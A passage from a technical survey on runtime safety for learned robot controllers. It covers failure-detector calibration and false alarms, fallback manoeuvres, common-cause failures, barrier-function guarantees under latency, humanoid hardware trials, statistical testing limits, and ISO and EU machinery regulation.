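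Monitors generalise less well than the simulated results suggest. *SAFE* sets its threshold on seen tasks, and its false alarm rate on unseen tasks exceeded the stated level in three of five benchmarks. In the towel and cleaning tasks of Xu and colleagues, successful runs in a changed scene were often slow or jerky. Most detectors performed worse in the changed scene when their thresholds were calibrated only in the original one, and in some cases they flagged most or nearly all of the successful runs. Recalibrating the threshold with successful runs from the new scene helped.

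Warning times can also be misleading. In one of the simulated benchmarks, successful runs end early and failed runs continue until a time limit, so a detector that only counts elapsed time would appear perfect. *SAFE* removes this advantage by comparing runs of the same task at the same length. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can also achieve a low detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run. More recent work measures timing more precisely. *FailureSpot* (2026) marks the start of each failure and any later recovery, and *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

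For a safety argument, the alarm must come before the robot leaves the states from which the fallback controller can recover, as the Simplex condition requires. Even these times don't measure whether it does, because that deadline doesn't depend on how the task ends. A robot can fail to fold a towel without harming anyone, and it can hit someone and still complete its task.

### The cost of false alarms

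A monitor that runs ten checks a second, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, raises 36 false alarms an hour. If each one stops the robot for 20 seconds and the stops don't overlap, the robot stands still for a fifth of the time. Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour shift would require a rate of about 0.00035% per check.

Requiring three alarms in a row removes most isolated errors, but it adds 0.2 s to reaction time, or 0.3 m of travel at 1.5 m/s. This rule helps less when errors last several checks, as they often do with consecutive images. Römer and colleagues found that summing scores over a short time window greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

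An alarm is also less useful when the policy rarely fails. Suppose 5% of runs fail and FIPER performs as in the table. In 1,000 runs, it flags about 46 of the 50 failures and 333 of the 950 successes, so only 12% of its alarms are real. If half of the runs fail, 72% are real. At the 5% failure rate, an operator sees about seven false alarms for every real one and may start to ignore all alarms.

*RESCUE* (2026) measures whether acting on an alarm helps. Its software restores a robot and its policy to their state at a given moment, then compares what happens with and without an intervention. Across 1,562 runs and 128,340 branches from restored states, some monitors with good detection and timing scores still did more harm than good once false alarms and interventions were counted against them. Whether a run could be saved also depended on the available intervention, so an alarm that is useful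 with one fallback controller may be useless with another.

### When stopping is not safe

An aircraft can't brake and wait, as a wheeled robot usually can, so it needs a different fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the one in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses a simple flight controller that takes over after a fault or attack and returns the drone to a safe, controllable state. Hovering is only a temporary solution, because it drains the battery and needs a position estimate to prevent drift.

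A walking humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over. To stop, it has to place a foot where its momentum will carry it to rest. In a simple pendulum model, this point lies v√(z/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the speed, z the height of the centre of mass and g gravitational acceleration. At 0.8 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this is 24 cm. Jerry Pratt and colleagues used this calculation in 2012 to keep a real two-legged robot upright after pushes. Their work shows how a humanoid might stop but doesn't prove that it can stop from any phase of a step, and no equivalent of the aircraft's tested manoeuvre seems to exist. If a person's foot is where the robot has to step, the monitor must raise the alarm at least one step earlier.

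A load can limit what a robot's fallback controller can do. If a box is 30 cm deep and its centre of mass is 90 cm above the platform, it starts to tip at a deceleration of about 1.6 m/s², so braking at 2 m/s² would tip it. Braking at 1.5 m/s² increases the stopping distance from a speed of 1.5 m/s from 1.0 to 1.2 m, so the alarm has to come 20 cm earlier. A robot arm that holds a pot of soup should keep its grip when it stops, so cutting all power is safe only if the brakes and the gripper hold without it. Lowering the pot onto a table is better in the long run, but the robot first has to find a free spot. Verified fallback controllers for such tasks seem to be missing.

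### One cause, two failures

A monitor adds little if it fails for the same reason as the controller. Suppose the controller's network overlooks a person in one of 1,000 encounters, and the monitor does so in one of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one of 100,000 encounters. If a tenth of the network's failures come from low sun that also blinds the monitor's camera, both fail in about one of 9,200. If half do, both fail in about one of 2,000, and a designer who multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

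Many failure detectors share internal features or estimates, as well as a camera, with the policy they monitor. *SAFE* uses the policy's internal features, and *FIPER* uses its image encoder. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes its failure predictor as independent, although it relies on the policy's own estimates of task progress and of which objects matter. Römer and colleagues argue that unusual features inside the policy indicate failure better than unusual raw images do. But if the shared encoder's features omit a glass door, the detector can't find it either.

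Different signals from one policy can still catch different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that works well when the robot moves jerkily with one that works well when it repeats the same action endlessly. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. Neither signal can reveal an object that the camera did not record.

Protecting against that requires a different kind of sensor, such as a lidar or a contact bumper, with its own processing. The fallback controller needs the same independence. The drone framework sends the necessary sensor data to both of its controllers, so a false position reading could mislead the simple one too. A wheeled robot can brake in a straight line using only its wheel sensors and brakes, but to swerve around a person it must rely on the perception that may have just failed.

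## Do the guarantees hold on real robots, and what do safety standards accept?

Most of the proofs in the earlier sections assume that the robot computes each command from current information and carries it out immediately. A real robot computes each command from slightly outdated information and holds it for some time, and its motors take time to respond. Because of these differences, the robot can exceed its safety limit even if the barrier function and the error margin are correct.

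### From the theorem to the machine

| Gap | What goes wrong | Known repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The robot moves while its command stays fixed | Tighten the condition by the most it can change in one period |
| Latency | The estimate describes where things were a moment ago | Predict the current state; add a margin for motion the robot can't predict |
| Actuator limits | The motors can't deliver the command, or deliver it late | Build the limits into the safe set; lower the decay rate |
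| Solver failure | The solver runs out of time and returns a wrong command or none | Use a closed-form solution where one exists; check every command before sending it |
| Slack | The software trades safety against performance | Try the hard constraint first; log every use of slack |
| Simplified model | A body with many joints doesn't move like the point in the proof | Bound or learn the tracking error and include it in the margin |

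Sampling does little harm in the running example if the decay rate γ is moderate. A robot that approaches at v = γh and holds this speed for T seconds multiplies h by 1 − γT, which is positive if γT is below 1. With ten updates a second, any γ below 10 per second is therefore safe. With γ = 12 and a nominal speed of 1 m/s, the robot can overshoot the limit by up to 1.7 cm. Joseph Breeden, Kunal Garg and Dimitra Panagou derived suitable margins for more complex dynamics in 2022.

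The age of the images matters more than the time between commands. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the network takes 0.12 seconds to process each one, and the filter issues 50 commands a second. Just before a new estimate arrives, the current one is based on an image 0.22 seconds old, and the robot holds the resulting command for another 0.02 seconds. At 1.5 m/s, the robot moves 3 cm between commands, but 36 cm in the 0.24 seconds from the image to the end of that command. If a person walks towards it at 1 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by 60 cm in that time. The robot can correct for its own 36 cm because it tracks its own motion, but the safety margin has to cover the other 24 cm.

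Slow motors can also break the guarantee. With γ = 1, the robot in the first section approaches the 0.5 m line without crossing it, provided its speed matches the command instantly. Suppose instead that its speed changes at a rate equal to the commanded speed minus the actual speed, divided by a lag of 0.5 seconds. Then h = e^(−t)cos t from the moment the filter begins to limit the speed, and the robot comes within 0.43 m of the person. The robot stays behind the line if 4γ times the lag is at most 1, so halving γ is enough to prevent the crossing.

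Slack can let the robot cross the safety boundary even when a safe command exists. Suppose the program minimises (v − 1)² + pδ² subject to v ≤ h + δ. It then uses some slack whenever the speed limit h is below 1 m/s, and the robot stops only at h = −1/p, which is 10 cm past the boundary for p = 10 and 1 mm past it for p = 1,000. A penalty proportional to δ instead of δ² avoids this if its weight is high enough.

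### A humanoid with a learned tracking error

The model of the robot's body is often the largest simplification. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) treat a Unitree G1 humanoid as a point that moves and turns at the commanded velocity, although the robot weighs about 40 kg and has 23 powered joints. A separate controller does the walking, and its tracking error is unknown. To learn this error, they recorded about six minutes of obstacle-free walking and trained a generative network on the differences between commanded and actual motion. They did this for two walking controllers, the manufacturer's and one they had trained.

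The network predicts the mean and covariance of the next tracking error from the last four states and commands. The software uses the predicted mean to correct the command, so the robot follows the intended velocity more closely. The covariance is used in the stochastic barrier condition described earlier, which requires h to keep a share α of its value on average. The designer chooses the permitted risk for the next K steps, and the software computes the α that achieves it. Near an obstacle, α rises and the filter becomes stricter, while in open space the filter hardly changes the command.

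The bound covers K = 10 steps of 0.01 seconds each, or a tenth of a second. For longer periods, Yang and colleagues add up the risks of successive 0.1-second windows. A designer who wants a risk below 1% per minute can therefore allow at most about 0.0017% per window.

The bound also needs a limit on the variance of h, which is taken from the largest value in the recorded data and can miss rare events. A stumble that happens once an hour, for example, has only about a 10% chance of appearing in six minutes of walking. The proof covers a single obstacle, with several obstacles left to future work. It counts violations only at the sampling times, although the robot moves just 5 mm between them at 0.5 m/s. A larger problem is that the written algorithm updates the covariance every ten steps, but on the robot the network runs only once every 120 steps, or 1.2 seconds.

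Yang and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials of 2,000 steps each and found fewer violations than the bound permits. But they measured the share of time steps in violation, while the theorem limits something closer to the share of ten-step windows that contain a violation. The share of time steps can be up to ten times lower.

The first tests on the real robot used fixed obstacles, alone and in groups, which the robot detected with its own lidar. When it followed a planned path without a filter, it did not completely avoid the obstacle. An ordinary barrier filter either let it collide or, with α = 0.99, made it extremely cautious. With SHIELD, it walked past the obstacle. In the outdoor tests, a person with a joystick steered the robot straight at pedestrians or let it stand until somebody came too close.

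These hardware trials don't test the probability bound. The paper doesn't report how many trials were run or how often h became negative, and it defines success as walking past the obstacles without contact. The safety margin extends 0.38 m from the robot's centre of mass, so the robot can leave the safe set without touching anything. The trials do show that the filter runs at 100 Hz on the robot's own computer and works with two walking controllers.

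### What other hardware trials tested

Several hardware trials from the earlier sections come closer to checking a guarantee, but most are too small to settle anything.

| Study | Hardware trial | Did it test the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Humanoid among obstacles and pedestrians | No; contact was the criterion, with no rate |
| Mestres and colleagues, 2025 | Slippery ramp, 4 successes in 5 runs | Barely; the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99% |
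| Tan and colleagues, 2025 | Drone with false position readings | In part; it checked the permitted square, but only for selected attacks |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026 | Four-legged robot, 13 successes in 15 runs | Yes, against a target of 90%; the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 98% |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Underwater robot and one moving obstacle | No; it was a demonstration |

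The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for independent runs. No number of successful runs can confirm a worst-case guarantee, but a single violation within the stated bounds refutes it. The most informative trial would therefore record the true estimation error and the true value of h throughout. If h became negative while the error was within its bound, the model or the software would have to contain a mistake. If the robot stayed safe while the error exceeded its bound, the theorem would not explain its safety.

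### From the simulator to the deployed robot

Simulated runs take little effort to produce, but it is unclear how well they predict the deployed robot's behavior. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, score each run by its robustness, the same kind of safety margin that the runtime monitors compute. The risk is a tail statistic of the negated robustness. For example, a risk of −0.3 m means that even the bad runs have a safety margin of 0.3 m.

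Suppose that, under matching random conditions, the deployed robot never strays more than Δ from the simulated one. Its robustness is then at most Δ lower in every run, and so

deployed risk ≤ simulated risk + Δ.

If the simulated risk is −0.3 m and Δ is 0.1 m, the deployed risk is at most −0.2 m. This bound holds for any risk measure that never falls when every loss rises and that shifts by c when every loss shifts by c. Value at risk and conditional value at risk both meet these conditions.

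The difficulty is Δ. If a new disturbance moves the robot by up to 1 cm per step, and each step multiplies existing differences by up to 1.1, the two paths can be 11.6 m apart after 50 steps. If each step multiplies them by 0.9 instead, the paths never differ by more than 10 cm. The second system is incrementally input-to-state stable, meaning that the distance between any two runs stays within a bound that depends on how much their disturbances differ, but not on time. Ordinary input-to-state stability instead bounds a run's distance from a fixed target.

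Both calculations assume that the deployed robot obeys the simulator's equations and differs only in its noise. For a robot with different dynamics, Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the path differences from pairs of runs under the same random conditions. They point out that this may be possible between two simulators but not necessarily with a real robot, and that anyone with runs of the real system could compute its risk directly.

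Their main test used a simulated one-tenth-scale car that steers through a corridor using 21 lidar rays. They trained six controllers with ideal lidar, then estimated the risk with five rays missing and with a generative lidar model trained on real data. The table gives the average over the worst 10% of runs, in centimetres, for two of the controllers. A positive number means the car came too close to the wall.

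| | Controller 1 | Controller 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal lidar | −8 | −4 |
| Five rays missing | 15 | 8 |
| Lidar model trained on real data | 17 | 10 |
| Bound on the previous row, from the largest path difference | 272 | 289 |
| Bound on the same row, from the worst 10% of path differences | 235 | 163 |

The bounds, which start from the case with missing rays, hold but are 14 to 28 times the estimated risk. A bound of 1.6 m is too loose to be useful for a car that is supposed to stay some centimetres from a wall. Simulation was also a poor guide to choosing a controller. Of the six controllers, controller 1 had the lowest risk with ideal lidar but the second highest with the realistic model, while controller 6 went from fifth lowest to lowest. In a second test, with an underwater vehicle, the ranking of controllers by risk was largely the same in a simplified model and a detailed physics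 engine. Both "deployed" systems were simulators, so neither test measured the gap between simulation and a physical machine.

Prithvi Akella, Wyatt Ubellacker and Aaron Ames measured the difference between a simulator's predictions and the motion of real robots, including a four-legged one, and found an upper limit on that difference that holds with a stated probability. They then added a disturbance of that size to the simulator and verified the controller there. Designers need far fewer real runs this way because they use them only to measure the simulator's error, but the limit holds only in conditions like those in which it was measured.

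### Three million hours without a failure

Testing the finished robot doesn't rely on a model being accurate, but it can't establish very low failure rates. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This probability is 5% when λ is about 3/n, so after n hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n per hour.

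| Failure-free hours | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | One in 10 hours |
| 3,000 | One in 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | One in 1,000,000 hours |

One robot would need 342 years to complete the 3 million hours in the last row. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need 125 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and the count restarts after any change that could affect safety, such as a retrained network. Also, 1,000 robots in one warehouse are not independent, because they all work under the same lamps and meet the same few hundred people.

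The figure of a million hours matches performance level d of ISO 13849, a standard for the control systems of machines. Safety engineers often require this level, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The calculation behind it mainly covers random hardware faults, for which manufacturers have failure data on each relay and sensor. When a network fails to detect a glass door, no part has broken, and engineers have no published failure rate to look up.

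### Combining proof, monitoring and testing

An assurance case is a written argument that divides a safety claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is built around such a case. For the robot and the person, a simplified version with invented numbers could contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps its distance while the estimation error is within its margin | Barrier proof that includes latency and motor lag |
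| The error exceeds the margin at most once in 100 hours | 300 independent hours against a laser reference, with no excess |
| The monitor catches at least 99% of excesses in time | 299 realistic injected faults, none missed |
| A separate lidar stops the robot in at least 99% of the cases that the monitor misses | Another 299 injected faults, none missed |

Multiplying the three rates gives one unprotected failure in a million hours. The evidence is 300 hours of testing and 598 fault tests, instead of three million hours of testing. The proof makes this possible because it lets testers count excessive errors instead of collisions, which are too rare to count. Each of the three test results has a confidence of 95%, so all three hold at once with a confidence of at least 85%.

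The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, as with a monitor and its controller. If 1% of the excessive errors also defeat the monitor and the lidar, the rate is one failure in about 9,900 hours, yet the evidence in the table would be the same. The safety case therefore needs a fifth claim, about common causes of failure, which is usually the hardest to support. Monitoring in service can help because a robot that logs every disagreement between its sensors keeps collecting evidence on the second claim after its release.

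### What robot standards ask

ISO 10218:2025, the two-part standard for industrial robots and their integration, could in principle accommodate a learned distance estimate. It adopts an earlier formula for the distance that a robot must keep from a person. The formula adds the distance the person walks until the robot has stopped, the distance the robot travels before and during braking, an allowance for reaching arms, and the uncertainty in both measured positions. A perception network's error margin belongs in the last term. For the wheeled robot from the monitoring example, driving at 1.5 m/s, the sum is 2.9 m plus the allowance for arms, assuming the person walks at the usual 1.6 m/s.

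That robot is only an arithmetic example, because, as BSI, the British standards body, points out, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around. BSI adds that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 applies to personal care robots, and its successor for service robots, which ISO (2024) circulated as a draft, was still unpublished in April 2026.

Humanoids in factories have no published standard of their own. ISO lists ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced, as a committee draft, and consultation on it was under way in June 2026. The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't apply to a humanoid that walks among pedestrians. Two other ISO standards are working drafts. ISO 26058-1 would cover industrial mobile robots that don't need active control to stay balanced, and ISO 25874 would set requirements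 common to industrial and service robots.

Two other documents directly address complex or learned software. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 gives guidance on AI in safety functions and sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards are enough to assess them and, if not, whether additional methods would be. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add them. ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, describes a form of runtime assurance for aircraft that resembles the Simplex architecture.

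None of these documents seems to name barrier functions as an accepted method. A proof could still support a safety argument under each of them:

| Document | What it asks of a learned safety function | What a barrier proof could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | A specified reliability, shown by analysis and tests | Part of the analysis, with the network's error as a separate input |
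| ISO 13482:2014 | Limits on the harm from wrong autonomous decisions | Evidence that a wrong decision can't override the filter |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Not settled, since the draft may change | Evidence about where the robot walks, but not that it stays upright |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Suitable methods for each desired property, or protection around the AI | A method for one property; support for a protective layer |
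| ASTM F3269 | A trustworthy monitor and recovery function around the complex function | Central evidence, if the filter or fallback controller has the proof |

The last row is the best match, because the unverified network can remain outside the trusted part of the system. However, if the filter relies on the network's distance estimate, the network becomes part of what must be trusted. A proof also covers only the calculation, not the computer that performs it. Functional safety standards require fault detection in the electronics and a controlled development process for the software. A research program on a general-purpose onboard computer would probably not meet these requirements.

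### Self-evolving behaviour in EU law

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to NSAI (2024), Ireland's standards authority. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of product that legally require third-party assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in.

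It is unclear whether a network that no longer learns after its release is "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek (2025) thinks it is, because it bases the definition on the ability to learn behaviour, whether during training or in operation. Practically every learned distance estimator with a safety function would then count as self-evolving. Intertek offers such assessments itself, and its reading doesn't bind the authorities. The law firm Baker McKenzie expected guidance from the European Commission in 2026.

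For control systems with such behaviour, the Regulation requires that the machine not act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time, and the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year. The first requirement is close to forward invariance. If the designer defines the movement space as the set where h(x) ≥ 0, a barrier proof addresses that requirement directly, although the assessor would still ask for evidence of the error bound.

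In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. The omnibus keeps the Machinery Regulation's start date of 20 January 2027, although industry representatives had asked for parts of the regulation to start later, as the consultancy IBF Solutions reported.

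The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. A hazard score that keeps a robot from hitting people meets this definition, but one that only smooths its route probably doesn't. The provider states the intended purpose, but would find it hard to call the score a convenience if a safety argument relied on it.

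Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can present a barrier proof as evidence under the Machinery Regulation. If a product follows the standards, though, authorities presume that it meets the requirements they cover. Intertek (2026) calls harmonised standards the most defensible basis for showing compliance. Until such standards exist for high-risk AI in machinery, the omnibus lets manufacturers rely on those written for the AI Act. A manufacturer who relies on a proof alone must convince the assessor of every assumption in it, including the braking model and the camera network's largest error.
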